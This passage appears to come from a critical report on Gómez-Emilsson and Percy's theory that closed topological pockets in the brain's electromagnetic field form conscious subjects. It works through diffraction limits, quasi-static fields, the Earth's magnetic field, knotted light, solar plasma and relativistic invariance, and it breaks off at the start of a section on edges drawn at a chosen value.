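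He builds the edge from topological defects instead. A defect is a point or line where a field's direction is undefined, like the crown of the head, around which the hair points every way. In a flat pattern of arrows, one can go once around a defect and add up how far the arrow's angle $\theta$ turns:

$$n = \frac{1}{2\pi}\oint d\theta$$

The arrow must end up pointing the way it began, so $n$ is always a whole number. It is +1 for a vortex, where the arrows circle the point, and −1 for an anti-vortex, where they come in along one axis and go out along another. A gentle disturbance can move a defect but can't change its $n$ by a fraction.

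If a vortex and an anti-vortex sit in an otherwise uniform flat field whose lines never begin or end, one line leaves the anti-vortex, loops around the vortex and returns. The lines inside that loop stay there, and the loop appears and disappears with the pair. In three dimensions, a pair of defects does not guarantee that lines stay enclosed. The magnet's sphere has two defects, one at each pole, where the magnet's field and the background cancel. When the magnet tilts, both defects survive but lines escape from the sphere.

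Gómez-Emilsson also considers whether the experience could be located in the defect itself. The tip of a pyramid is a single point, but several faces meet there, so it reflects the shape around it. A knot in a loop of string can't come undone as the loop shrinks, so a loop shrunk to a point would seem to hold the whole knot there. If a pocket could shrink like that, all its contents would literally be in one place.

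He rejects the idea because of the diffraction limit. Waves can't carry detail much finer than half their wavelength, so squeezing a pattern into a width $L$ takes a frequency of at least about

$$f = \frac{v}{2L}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the waves. Waves of activity cross the cortex at very roughly 0.3 metres per second, so at 40 cycles per second the finest detail is about 4 millimetres wide. Packing an experience into one micrometre would take about 150,000 cycles per second, far faster than neurons can fire. He concludes that the experience fills the pocket and the defects only bound it.

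The conclusion that a point cannot hold an experience is sensible, since the field at a point is only six numbers, but the argument from the diffraction limit has a problem. If the limit is 4 millimetres, a pocket 5 centimetres across has room for only about two thousand separate patches, which seems few for a visual scene. The limit may not apply, because it holds for travelling waves, and close to its sources an electric field can vary over distances as short as the thickness of a membrane. A pocket could then hold far more patches, but the diffraction limit would no longer explain why a point cannot hold an experience.

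The pocket also lasts longer in the essay, perhaps tens of milliseconds rather than the few suggested in the 2023 paper. One cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm takes 25 milliseconds, which gives signals time to cross the pocket. Gómez-Emilsson says the framework doesn't depend on this figure and could accommodate the philosopher David Pearce's estimate, measured in femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). But light travels only about 0.3 micrometres in one femtosecond, so no signal could cross a pocket of brain tissue in that time.

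What closes a pocket in time is unclear, because field lines are curves through space at one instant. The natural reading is that a pocket begins when its surface closes and ends when the surface opens. This doesn't cover boundaries that are closed only along time, which may exist according to the 2024 slides.

### What makes the interior one thing

Gómez-Emilsson concedes that the field at each point inside a pocket changes according to conditions right next to it, and that a closed edge does nothing by itself to join those points together. An earlier post, *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2026), put it more bluntly: "Continuity isn’t holism." It ruled out soap bubbles and large standing waves as genuine wholes because local forces account for everything they do. This argument undercuts the 2023 premise that a field is unified by nature.

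His proposed remedy is a sum over histories, also called a path integral, which is a method from quantum physics. To find how likely a system is to go from one state to another, physicists consider every way it could get there and add a contribution from each:

$$K = \sum_{\text{histories}} e^{iS/\hbar}$$

The probability comes from the squared magnitude of $K$. Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $S$ is the action, a number that depends on the whole history. Gómez-Emilsson proposes that the pocket's edge limits which histories are possible, and that the sum covers the whole region over its whole lifetime. The pocket would then be a single object, and its successive instants would be slices that an observer imposes on it.

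But in ordinary field physics the action is itself a sum of local pieces:

$$S = \int \mathcal{L}\; d^3x\, dt$$

The value of $\mathcal{L}$ at each point depends only on the field at that point and how the field is changing there. Richard Feynman, who developed the path integral method, showed in 1948 that it gives the same predictions as Schrödinger's equation, which describes how a quantum state changes from one instant to the next. The method is another way of writing the same physics, so it can't connect distant parts of the pocket that the usual equations leave unconnected.

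Even the quantum part of the method is unnecessary for a field as large as the brain's. When the action is huge compared with $\hbar$, the contributions of most histories cancel, leaving the classical field, which obeys the classical equations. A field of 3 volts per metre filling a cubic centimetre for 25 milliseconds has an action of very roughly $10^{16}\hbar$.

The method also works for any region. Physicists could write a sum over histories for the field in a pocket, half a pocket or a kettle, fixing the values at the edges each time. If the sum were enough to unify a region, it would unify all of these, and the topological edge would be unnecessary.

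Gómez-Emilsson compares the pocket's interior to a toy network he designed. In this network, nodes that can all reach one another along one-way links form a unit. A ranking procedure runs inside each unit until it settles, and only the result passes to the other units. The network has wholes in a sense, but only because its rules hide the unfinished steps and pause everything else until the procedure settles. Nothing pauses the rest of the brain while a pocket settles.

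His best physical example is the Aharonov–Bohm effect. When an electron can pass on either side of a long, thin coil, the magnetic field inside the coil changes the electron's behaviour even though the field is zero everywhere the electron goes. The shift in the electron's phase is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{e\Phi}{\hbar}$$

where $e$ is the electron's charge and $\Phi$ is the total magnetic flux through the coil. The effect does depend on something that no single point of the path reveals. But the electron responds only to the total, and many different arrangements of the field inside the coil give the same total. The effect therefore can't explain how the parts of a richly structured interior come together.

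Some physical states don't break down into separate states of their parts, and *The Reality of Wholes* gives superconductors as an example. If the field in a pocket were in such a quantum state, the unity would come from that state rather than from the closed edge. The state would also have to last tens of milliseconds in warm tissue, about ten trillion times longer than the femtoseconds that Pearce allows.

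Gómez-Emilsson thinks a path integral is closer to the right "mathematical grammar" for consciousness than a series of snapshots, but he doesn't claim that writing one down explains consciousness, and he leaves open which dynamics would do the joining. At the end of the essay he relies on units that a system's own dynamics create, rather than units a theorist specifies in advance. He had argued in *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* that only systems that create their own units could bind an experience even in principle. He places the essay's continuous field one level below such systems, because someone still has to specify which part of the field counts. By his earlier standard, the essay's picture isn't enough unless real pockets turn out to be units that the field's own dynamics create, which he regards as an open empirical question.

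He writes that researchers still need to identify the field quantities whose topology matters and show that the right structures occur in brains at the right scales. They also still need to show that these structures change when the unity of experience changes, and that disturbing them alters experience in ways that ordinary measures of synchrony or information flow don't predict.

He also has no worked-out account of why a given pocket is one experience and not another. His best suggestion is that the lungs, heart, gut and blood vessels impose their own geometry on the cortex's field, and he offers this as a reason why psychedelic visions look organic. He accepts that the project could fail if the topology is real physics but has nothing to do with consciousness.

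## Whether the brain's field forms closed pockets

Field pockets can be conscious subjects only if brains contain them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argued that this is plausible because closed and knotted fields occur elsewhere in physics, and they left the search for pockets in brains to later modelling. Textbook formulas are enough for a first check. The general facts about fields and tissue come from published work, but the calculations that apply them to pockets are original and use typical values, and they are not published criticisms.

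### Why electric lines can't close

Charges and currents in the brain change slowly by the standards of electromagnetism. The electric field then follows from the voltage $\varphi$ at each point:

$$\mathbf{E} = -\nabla\varphi$$

The electric field points in the direction where voltage falls fastest. Voltage therefore drops continuously along a field line, so the line can't return to its starting point.

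The exception is induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces an electric field that circles around it. The quasi-static approximation ignores induction and treats a slowly changing field as if it were steady at each instant. *Considerations of quasi-stationarity in electrophysiological systems* (Plonsey and Heppner, 1967) sets out when this approximation is valid for electrical signals in living tissue. *Apparent extracellular current density and extracellular space* (2012) treats induction in tissue as negligible below a million cycles per second, and brain rhythms reach at most a few hundred cycles per second.

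Faraday's law shows how little room induction leaves. If an electric line does close, the field strength added up along it must equal the rate at which the magnetic flux $\Phi$ through the loop changes:

$$\oint E\,d\ell = \left|\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\right|$$

For a circle of radius $r$, in a magnetic field of peak strength $B$ that oscillates $f$ times per second, the average electric field along the line can be at most

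$$\bar{E} = \pi f r B$$

The review *Magnetoencephalography* puts the magnetic fields measured from neurons at 10 femtotesla to 1 picotesla (a trillionth of a tesla). A 1-picotesla field oscillating at 40 cycles per second would induce an average electric field of at most six trillionths of a volt per metre around a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres. Even if the magnetic field deep in the brain were a thousand times stronger, the limit would be six billionths of a volt per metre.

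Active cortex has fields of a few volts per metre, so a closed field line would need the ordinary field to cancel almost perfectly along its entire path. An irregular field normally cancels only at scattered points, so no such path several centimetres long exists.

At the size and speed of neural activity, the brain's electric field lines therefore can't form loops like those in QRI's drawing of a pocket. The same is true within any single frequency band, because each band of the field is the slope of the same band of the voltage.

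Frank, Galinsky and colleagues (2025) dispute part of the quasi-static approximation in *Imaging of brain electric field networks with spatially resolved EEG*. They argue that modellers wrongly ignore how the electric field changes with time in uneven tissue, and that such tissue supports slow electrical waves throughout the brain. But they still treat induction as negligible and derive the field from a voltage, which are the assumptions that matter here.

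Wang, Peterchev and colleagues (2024), in *Quasistatic approximation in neuromodulation*, consider neglecting capacitance, the tissue's ability to store charge, to be the weakest part of the approximation. They report that the capacitive current is about 10% of the ordinary current at the frequencies of most brain stimulation, and possibly more than half of it below 100 cycles per second, though these figures are uncertain. Capacitance affects the field's strength and timing, but the field still follows the slope of the voltage, so its lines can't form closed loops.

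### Magnetic lines and the Earth's field

The 2023 paper states that magnetic lines "almost always" form closed loops, and cites Wolski's *Theory of electromagnetic fields* (2011). Wolski derives closed circles around a long straight wire, whose symmetry allows no other shape. Most arrangements of current lack this symmetry. Žugec, Friščić and colleagues (2026) write in *A stop to field line misconceptions* that magnetic lines "almost never" close.

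The absence of magnetic charges doesn't force magnetic field lines to close. *A Taxonomy of Magnetostatic Field Lines* (Franklin, Griffiths and Schroeter, 2026) gives a simple example. A current in a ring produces closed field lines around the wire. If a second current runs along the ring's axis, each line winds around the ring like a coiled spring. Except at special ratios of the two currents, the line never meets its own beginning, and it gradually covers a doughnut-shaped surface. Other lines run off to infinity, spiral into a wire, wander chaotically or stop where the field is zero.

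A magnetic field line can cover a doughnut-shaped surface without ever closing, and no field line crosses that surface. A magnetic pocket could therefore exist without closed lines, so a fair test has to look for closed surfaces as well as closed lines.

The Earth's magnetic field rules out both in an ordinary head. It is about 50 microtesla, roughly 500 million times the brain's field at the scalp. Neurons' magnetic fields are stronger inside the brain, but even at a generous estimate of 1 nanotesla, the Earth's field is 50,000 times stronger.

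The total field therefore points almost exactly along the Earth's field throughout the head. If $z$ is distance in that direction and $s$ is distance along a line, then

$$\frac{dz}{ds} = \frac{B_z}{|\mathbf{B}|} \approx 1$$

$z$ always increases along a field line, so the line can't return to an earlier point. Even with the generous figure, a line that crosses 20 centimetres of the head drifts sideways by at most about 4 micrometres.

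Closed surfaces fail for a similar reason. Every closed surface has a point that lies farthest along $z$, and there the surface faces straight along $z$. The component of the field through the surface at that point is

$$\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{n} = B_z \approx 50\ \mu\text{T}$$

A sealed surface needs this to be zero at every point, so no sealed surface exists in the total magnetic field of the head.

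This holds for a field averaged over many molecules. Each hydrogen nucleus is a tiny magnet, and very close to it, its field is stronger than the Earth's. The formula for a magnet pointing against a uniform field gives a spherical pocket with a radius of about 0.4 nanometres around a lone hydrogen nucleus. But a glass of water has the same nuclei, and such pockets have nothing to do with neural activity.

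### Counting only the brain's own frequencies

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy could reply that the seal they claim holds only within a pocket's own range of frequencies. The Earth's field is almost steady, so a defender could subtract it and look for pockets in the part of the field that oscillates at, say, 1 to 100 cycles per second.

This reply has some physical basis. A steady magnetic field induces no electric field. *Moving Magnetic Flux and Electromagnetic Induction* (2026) argues that when there are several magnetic sources, the induced electric field is the sum of each source's contribution and need not correspond to the total magnetic field. The brain's changing contribution is therefore more than a mathematical convenience.

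But household wiring also produces a magnetic field in that band, commonly around 0.1 microtesla at 50 or 60 cycles per second. That is about a million times the brain's field at the scalp. The wiring's field varies little across a head, so for nearly all of each cycle it keeps the brain's field lines from closing, as the Earth's field does. A defender would have to exclude this field too, or accept that a person's boundary depends on whether nearby appliances are running.

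Filtering out 50 cycles per second could remove the field from mains electricity, but the brain also has activity at that frequency. The relevant field could instead be defined as whatever neurons produce, but then the neurons would determine what counts as part of the field, when the proposal was to find the boundary in the field itself.

The duration of a pocket creates a further problem. Nobody can tell two frequencies apart in a stretch of time $T$ unless they differ by roughly

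$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{T}$$

In the 2023 paper's working example, a pocket lasts a few milliseconds. A 5-millisecond recording can only distinguish frequencies at least 200 cycles per second apart, so within the pocket's lifetime a rhythm of 40 cycles per second can't be separated from a steady field. A longer recording can separate them, but then the pocket's edge depends on what the field does before the pocket forms and after it ends. The tens of milliseconds in the 2026 essay are barely long enough to separate the rhythm from the steady field.

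It is also unclear how to choose the frequency band. The field lines form one pattern between 8 and 12 cycles per second and a different one between 30 and 80. Both patterns are present at once, and nothing about the frequencies identifies one range as the person's.

Gómez-Emilsson's 2026 concession that someone has to specify which part of the field counts covers its modes and ranges of fluctuation too.

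Brain tissue could in principle set the filter's upper frequency limit, because cell membranes respond more weakly to fast electric fields than to slow ones. But this limit is gradual and differs between cells. It also applies to electric fields, whereas the filter was meant to solve a problem with magnetic ones.

### Surfaces that no electric line crosses

The brain's electric field is more likely than its magnetic field to form closed pockets. The Earth's magnetic field doesn't pose the same problem for it, and the body's conducting fluids keep out almost all of the electric field in outdoor air, which is about 100 volts per metre. The brain's electric field lines can't form closed loops, but they can stay on one side of a surface.

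Suppose two equal sources of current sit one millimetre apart in uniform tissue. On the flat plane halfway between them, the field runs parallel to the plane, so every field line that starts at the left-hand source stays on the left. The plane is a sharp boundary, and its position doesn't depend on a threshold.

With many sources and sinks, surfaces of this kind divide the whole field into cells. A sink is a place where current leaves the surrounding fluid, for example by entering a neuron. Each cell contains all the points whose field lines run from one particular source to one particular sink. Its walls consist of field lines, so no line crosses them. The chemist Richard Bader used the same kind of walls in the density of electrons to divide molecules into atoms.

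Such cells could serve as pockets, but their size is a problem. If a region of uniform tissue has no sources or sinks inside it, and its surface has an outward direction $\mathbf{n}$, then

$$\int_V \sigma E^2\,dV = -\oint \varphi\,\sigma\,\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA$$

The left side is the heat that the current produces in the region each second. If no line crosses the surface, the right side is zero, so the field is zero everywhere inside. A sealed region can therefore have a field only if it contains its own sources and sinks, with currents that balance.

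In cortex, the field's sources and sinks are patches of active membrane. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds roughly a billion synapses. If one in a hundred is active at once, neighbouring active synapses are about five micrometres apart. Some of the field's cells may be long threads that run between distant sources and sinks, but these threads are thin and tightly packed. No single cell fills several centimetres of brain, the size Gómez-Emilsson and Percy gave in their working example.

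Joining neighbouring cells doesn't solve this. If two cells share a wall, the outer surface of the pair is also sealed, and so is the outer surface of any larger group. A theorist can find a sealed region around half the cortex, or half the cortex and a slice of the thalamus, but nothing about the field singles out either one.

The skin, however, is one sealed surface on a human scale. Wang and colleagues note that where tissue meets a non-conducting material, the electric field just inside the tissue has no component perpendicular to the boundary. Air hardly conducts, so the brain's currents run along the inside of the skin and return. At 40 cycles per second, the current that leaks into the air as a changing field is less than one part in 100 million.

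The boundary between skin and air is sharp, but it is the wrong one for a conscious subject because it also encloses the feet and the liver. When two people hold hands, current can pass between them, so a single closed surface surrounds them both, yet neither feels the other's pain. A person in a bath likewise shares a surface with the water. A potato also has such a boundary, because it too differs from the surrounding air.

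### How much to smooth the field

Dividing the field into pockets between synapses assumes that the field has been smoothed. The fluid around neurons is salt water, with ions roughly two nanometres apart, and field lines end on the negative ones. In the unsmoothed field, the pockets are therefore nanometres wide or smaller, and they rearrange in less than a billionth of a second as the ions move.

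Neuroscientists reasonably ignore this and work with averages. According to Wang and colleagues, modellers of brain stimulation usually treat tissue as a bulk material without individual cells. *A generalized theory for current-source density analysis in brain tissue* (2011) writes Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, for averages of the fields. Averages are fine for predicting what an electrode will record, because small changes in the averaging have little effect on the prediction, but those same changes can greatly alter the field's topology.

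Suppose the voltage along a strip of cortex rises and falls by 100 microvolts on either side of its average once every centimetre. Add a ripple of 1 microvolt that repeats every 50 micrometres. The ripple would hardly show on a graph of the voltage. But a wave of height $V$ and length $\lambda$ has a peak field of

$$E_{\text{peak}} = \frac{2\pi V}{\lambda}$$

which is 0.06 volts per metre for the large wave and 0.13 for the ripple. The ripple therefore controls the direction of the field, which reverses about 400 times in each centimetre. Averaging over 100 micrometres removes the ripple completely and leaves two reversals.

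The number of boundaries therefore depends on the width over which the field is averaged. Gómez-Emilsson preferred a continuous field to a network partly because the spacing of a network's units limits how many topological defects fit, and partly because someone has to choose the units. Smoothing the field raises both problems again, because the averaging width limits how much detail remains and someone has to choose it.

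A defender could argue that the size of a neuron might be a natural width for averaging the field, because a neuron's response to an electric field depends on the voltage difference across its length. But neurons range from tens of micrometres to several millimetres, and nothing requires a person's boundary to depend on an average over the length of one kind of cell. A physical law that picked out a single width would remove the objection, but no such law is known.

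### Knotted light

Closed fields exist outside brains, as in the knotted light that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite. In 1989, the physicist Antonio Rañada described solutions of Maxwell's equations in empty space in which the field lines are closed and linked. In 2008, William Irvine and Dirk Bouwmeester studied how these solutions behave and worked out how tightly focused laser beams might approximate them.

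These solutions consist of electromagnetic waves, so the diffraction limit applies to them. In brain tissue, a wave at 40 cycles per second is about 900 metres long. A knot a few centimetres wide would need a frequency of around a billion cycles per second, tens of millions of times higher. The same problem applies to total internal reflection, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also cite, and to the resonant box in their 2024 slides, because both need a space that isn't tiny compared with the wavelength.

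Knotted light is also a poor example of containment. In Rañada's solutions, the field lines stay closed and linked while the energy spreads out at the speed of light, so a knot ten centimetres wide leaves its original region in under a nanosecond.

Researchers have also made knotted optical vortices, which the 2023 paper mentions. These are knotted lines along which the intensity of a laser beam falls to zero. They last as long as the laser supplies the beam, but they are not loops of electric or magnetic field lines.

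### Why the Sun is different

Solar eruptions are a stronger example. The Sun's outer atmosphere is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that conducts electricity very well. The magnetic field moves with the gas almost as if frozen into it, so motions at the Sun's surface can twist the field for days and store energy in it. Magnetic reconnection, in which field lines break and rejoin in a new pattern, releases that energy.

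What protects the pattern is the conductivity of the gas. A magnetic pattern of size $L$ fades from a material of conductivity $\sigma$ and magnetic permeability $\mu$ over roughly the magnetic diffusion time:

$$\tau = \mu\sigma L^2$$

For a region of the Sun's outer atmosphere 10,000 kilometres across, with a conductivity of a million siemens per metre, the result is about four million years. Reconnection happens much faster because it takes place in very thin layers, where $L$ is small. For a head 0.1 metres across, with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the sum is

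$$\tau = (1.26\times10^{-6})(0.3)(0.1)^2 \approx 4\times10^{-9}\ \text{s}$$

or about 4 nanoseconds. The brain's magnetic field therefore follows the brain's currents almost immediately. If the currents change so that a pattern opens, nothing in the tissue holds it closed, and no twist can build up as it does on the Sun.

There is also very little energy to release. A magnetic field $B$ stores $B^2/2\mu_0$ of energy per cubic metre. If the brain's own field averaged 0.1 nanotesla, a hundred times the top of the range that magnetoencephalography records, the total energy in a volume of 1.4 litres would be about $6\times10^{-18}$ joules. A cell gets roughly that much from splitting 70 molecules of ATP, the molecule that fuels most of its work.

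A pocket that lasts for milliseconds would also need something that makes it the same pocket from one instant to the next. In the solar plasma, physicists can follow a field line reliably by tracking the moving gas, which carries the line along. Žugec and colleagues point out that in general there is no unique way to define how a field line moves, and that reasonable definitions can give speeds faster than light. Brain tissue doesn't carry its field lines along, so following one requires a convention.

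The 2023 paper's other examples also depend on a material. Skyrmions are whirls in a solid's magnetisation, and interactions between the solid's atoms help keep them stable. Light resonates differently in a ring shaped like a Möbius strip than in an ordinary ring because the solid strip guides it. These cases show that topology can matter in physics, but brain tissue would need some comparable way to hold a field's shape.

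### Whether a closed edge keeps anything out

Even if a sealed surface formed at the right size, it would still have to keep out energy and information in its own frequency range.

The plane between two current sources is an easy test. Place the sources at 0 and 1 millimetre, and consider a point at 0.75 millimetres, on the right-hand source's side of the plane. The field from each source weakens with the square of distance, so the left-hand source contributes

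$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.75}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{9}$$

as much as the right-hand one. If the left-hand source starts to oscillate, the field at that point oscillates too, although no field line from the left ever reaches it. Lines show the direction of the total field and not where each part of it came from.

Wang and colleagues list linearity among the standard assumptions of stimulation modelling. It means that the properties of tissue don't depend on how strong the field is, and it lets modellers add the fields of several electrodes. By the same principle of superposition, an outside source in linear tissue contributes the same field whether or not a closed surface lies in between. This holds at every frequency, so a 40 Hz source outside the pocket produces a 40 Hz field inside it.

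A long coil of wire gives a magnetic example. Nearly all the magnetic field is inside the coil, and almost none crosses its sides. When the current in the coil changes, an electric field still appears outside and can drive current in another wire wrapped around the coil, as in a transformer. *Moving Magnetic Flux and Electromagnetic Induction* discusses this case and concludes that magnetic flux can move through places where the total magnetic field is zero.

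Energy can also cross such a surface, because it flows at right angles to both the electric and magnetic fields. If neither field's lines cross the surface, both fields run along it, so any energy flow there goes straight through. Where the two fields are parallel, no energy flows.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's traffic jam analogy suggests how a field boundary might block signals. Cars block one another because they respond to one another, whereas fields in linear tissue pass through each other. But neurons respond nonlinearly to voltage, so a boundary in the field could conceivably set off a boundary in firing, which could then block signals. The neurons, rather than the field's topology, would then form the barrier, and whether it formed would depend on how strongly fields influence firing.

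Part of the proposal still holds. Once researchers fix the averaging width, the brain's electric field has definite points where it is zero and definite surfaces that its lines don't cross. They could map these and check whether they change when experience does. Gómez-Emilsson also allows that the relevant field might not be electromagnetic, and suggests quantum fields or another continuous medium. A different medium could avoid the limits set by the Earth's field and slow brain rhythms, but its proponents would have to show that its pockets reach the size of a person's experience and confine something.

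## Whether a topological edge is the same for every observer

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider it desirable, but perhaps not strictly necessary, for a subject's edge to be frame-invariant. They argue that relativity rules out exact synchrony as the source of that edge but does not affect topology. Both claims can be checked with standard formulas. The estimates for magnets and brains below are this report's own and use typical values.

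### Synchrony and relativity

Observers who move relative to one another disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time. Suppose two events are simultaneous for one observer and a distance $\Delta x$ apart. For an observer moving at speed $v$ along the line between them, the events are separated by a time

$$\Delta t' = \gamma\,\frac{v\,\Delta x}{c^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

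where $c$ is the speed of light and $\gamma$ is almost exactly 1 at everyday speeds.

Suppose that neurons form one subject because they oscillate exactly in step. They may be in step for someone sitting nearby but not for someone walking past, and whether a person is conscious can't depend on an observer's motion. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy add that each of us could then count only our own consciousness as unified, which would be "an unexpected proof of solipsism". Parts of one brain also move slightly relative to each other, so exact synchrony couldn't unify even a single brain.

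However, the disagreement is only about $1.7\times10^{-18}$ seconds for a walker moving at 1 metre per second past a brain 15 centimetres long. One cycle of a 40-hertz gamma rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, about 15 million billion times longer. Even for an observer moving at nearly the speed of light, the disagreement is at most half a nanosecond, measured in the brain's rest frame, or one fifty-millionth of a cycle.

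The argument therefore rules out exact synchrony, which no real neurons achieve, since a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. It does not affect a theory that tolerates a mismatch of a millisecond. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy concede that inexact synchrony may survive, but ask what sets the tolerance. They suggest the shortest interval the system can perceive, although this would differ between systems and over time. This is the threshold problem again, and it would exist even without relativity.

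A theorist could also define synchrony in the brain's own rest frame. Physicists similarly define an unstable particle's lifetime in the particle's rest frame, and all observers agree on the result. A reader commenting on Gómez-Emilsson's 2026 essay proposed the same approach for experience, and added that nobody has examined their own experience from a fast-moving frame to see whether it stays the same.

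Gómez-Emilsson insists on frame invariance for a more philosophical reason. In the 2023 blog post, he wrote that QRI had assumed it since its founding, because experiences have "inherent existence" and whatever depends on a frame of reference lacks it. He gave the example of measuring the world from a banana. The measurements at its two ends would come together only in the mind of whoever reads them. This is a fair argument that choosing coordinates doesn't unify anything, but it doesn't show that a physical process described in its own rest frame is any less real.

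### How motion mixes the fields

The 2023 post states that "the topology of a vector field is Lorentz invariant", meaning that it stays the same when we switch from one observer's coordinates to another's. Gómez-Emilsson admitted in the post that he was not completely sure this held for every topological feature of the electromagnetic field, and that Creon Levit had raised a technical worry about it.

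The worry is justified, because motion changes the fields as well as the coordinates. The lecture notes *Electromagnetism and relativity* give the rules for an observer moving at speed $v$ in the $x$ direction:

$$E'_x = E_x, \quad E'_y = \gamma(E_y - vB_z), \quad E'_z = \gamma(E_z + vB_y)$$

$$B'_x = B_x, \quad B'_y = \gamma\left(B_y + \frac{v}{c^2}E_z\right), \quad B'_z = \gamma\left(B_z - \frac{v}{c^2}E_y\right)$$

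When two observers move relative to each other, the electric field one measures depends partly on the magnetic field the other measures, and vice versa. Einstein wrote in the *Princeton Lectures* that a field which seems purely electric in one coordinate system has magnetic components in another.

The same lecture notes consider a long, straight line of charge. For an observer at rest beside it, the magnetic field is zero everywhere, so there are no magnetic field lines. An observer moving along the line, however, finds a magnetic field proportional to $(0, z, -y)$, whose field lines are infinitely many closed circles around the charge.

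The small magnet that points against a uniform background field, with its sealed sphere, is a more favourable case. If there is no electric field, a moving observer finds the sphere flattened in the direction of motion but still sealed. Now add a vertical electric field of 100 volts per metre, as in outdoor air, and let the magnet's axis be vertical too. A person walking past finds an extra horizontal magnetic field of

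$$\frac{vE}{c^2} \approx 1.1\times10^{-15}\ \text{T}$$

For someone walking, the background field is tilted very slightly relative to the magnet, so some field lines escape from a pocket that is closed for someone standing still. If a sealed magnetic surface were the edge of a subject, these two people would disagree about whether the subject exists.

### When field lines keep their connections

van Enk (2013), in *The covariant description of electric and magnetic field lines of null fields*, calls the concept of a field line "intrinsically non-relativistic", for two reasons. Electric and magnetic fields turn into each other under a change of frame, and all the points on a line are at the same time, which is a different set of events for each observer.

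Physicists have nevertheless worked out when observers can agree. W. A. Newcomb showed in 1958 that a description of magnetic lines valid in all frames exists only if the electric and magnetic fields are perpendicular everywhere:

$$\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{B} = 0$$

Newcomb also proved a theorem about plasmas that obey the ideal Ohm's law,

$$\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity of the fluid. If a magnetic line connects two bits of such a plasma at one time, some magnetic line connects them at every later time. Pegoraro (2012), in *Covariant form of the ideal magnetohydrodynamic "connection theorem" in a relativistic plasma*, rederived the theorem in a form that holds for all observers. Two bits of plasma that one observer considers at the same moment are at different moments for another. The second observer can slide one of them along its path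 until the times match again, and the ideal Ohm's law guarantees that this doesn't break the connection.

The theorem has a geometrical version. As a magnetic line moves with the plasma, it sweeps out a two-dimensional surface in spacetime. Pegoraro (2016), in *Covariant Magnetic Connection Hypersurfaces*, showed that all observers agree on these surfaces, and that each observer's magnetic lines are slices through them at one moment of that observer's time. The paper left open how to carry over finer topological properties, such as the braiding of lines.

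Pegoraro's result also requires the magnetic field to be stronger than the electric field ($E < cB$). The charged line doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't apply to it even though its fields are perpendicular.

Brain tissue doesn't meet the conditions either. For the tissue to satisfy the ideal Ohm's law with an electric field of 3 volts per metre in the Earth's magnetic field, it would have to flow at

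$$v = \frac{E}{B} = \frac{3}{5\times10^{-5}} = 60{,}000\ \text{m/s}$$

or 60 kilometres per second. Blood flows at less than a metre or so per second. The weaker condition that the two fields be perpendicular fails too, because the electric field in cortex points in all directions while the total magnetic field points almost exactly along the Earth's.

Knotted light, the example that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite, meets Newcomb's condition. Van Enk calculated how surfaces made up of field lines in Rañada's solutions appear from frames moving at half the speed of light, and found them distorted but still closed and doughnut-shaped. So field topology is the same for every observer in some of the fields the proposal borrows from physics, but not in the kind of field a brain produces.

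In everyday life, observers disagree only slightly about a brain's electric field lines. A person walking at 1 metre per second through the Earth's magnetic field measures an extra electric field of up to 50 microvolts per metre, about one part in 60,000 of the field in active cortex. Most boundaries made of field lines would shift only slightly. But the disagreement about synchrony was even smaller, at one part in 15 million billion of a cycle. A theorist who rejects synchrony because observers disagree about it even slightly must therefore reject electric field lines too, and if small disagreements are acceptable, the relativistic objection to synchrony no longer applies.

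### Pockets that every observer agrees on

The claim is sound for a region of spacetime defined in a way that doesn't depend on the observer. A change of observer relabels the points of spacetime continuously and reversibly, so it can stretch the region but can't tear it, join it to another or open a hole in it. All observers therefore agree on the region's topology. It helps to treat a pocket as a four-dimensional object, because observers may still disagree about how many separate pieces it has at a given moment.

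The electromagnetic field has two quantities that are the same for all observers and can be calculated from its values at a point. Every other such quantity is a combination of them:

$$I_1 = E^2 - c^2B^2, \qquad I_2 = \mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{B}$$

Physicists use the whole field in this way when the choice of reference frame matters a great deal. *General Relativistic and Non-Inertial Effects on Magnetic Reconnection Rates* (2026), for instance, defines magnetic reconnection using only invariant features of the full electromagnetic field, without first separating it into electric and magnetic parts.

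A pocket could be a region where $I_1$ is positive, meaning that the electric field outweighs the magnetic one. Zero is then a natural dividing line, not a chosen threshold. In a head, the Earth's field sets the comparison at

$$cB = (3\times10^8)(5\times10^{-5}) = 15{,}000\ \text{V/m}$$

If we smooth out the fields of individual ions, only the fields inside cell membranes exceed this, at around ten million volts per metre. The pockets would therefore be thin shells around cells and their internal compartments, in the liver as much as in the brain. A nerve impulse would also cut a neuron's shell into pieces, because the membrane voltage changes sign as the impulse passes, and the field is close to zero where the sign changes.

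Counting only the brain's own fields has the opposite effect. Just outside the head, the brain's electric field is about a thousandth of a volt per metre, about 30 times larger than $c$ times its magnetic field. $I_1$ is therefore still positive there, and the region doesn't end at the skull.

Surfaces where $I_2$ is zero might close at various sizes, but the regions they enclose would rearrange whenever a person turned their head. The Earth's magnetic field dominates in the head, so $I_2$ is zero wherever the brain's electric field has no component along it, and turning the head changes that component everywhere.

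The remaining option is to build an edge from points where both fields vanish. Pegoraro notes that all observers agree on these points. But all six field components must be zero at once, and spacetime has only four coordinates, so an irregular field normally has no such points. They can occur in an ideal plasma because the electric field vanishes wherever the magnetic field does. In a head, the Earth's magnetic field keeps the total magnetic field from vanishing.

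### Edges at a chosen value

An edge can also depend on an observer's choice of convention, even if nobody is moving, as an edge drawn at a particular voltage does.

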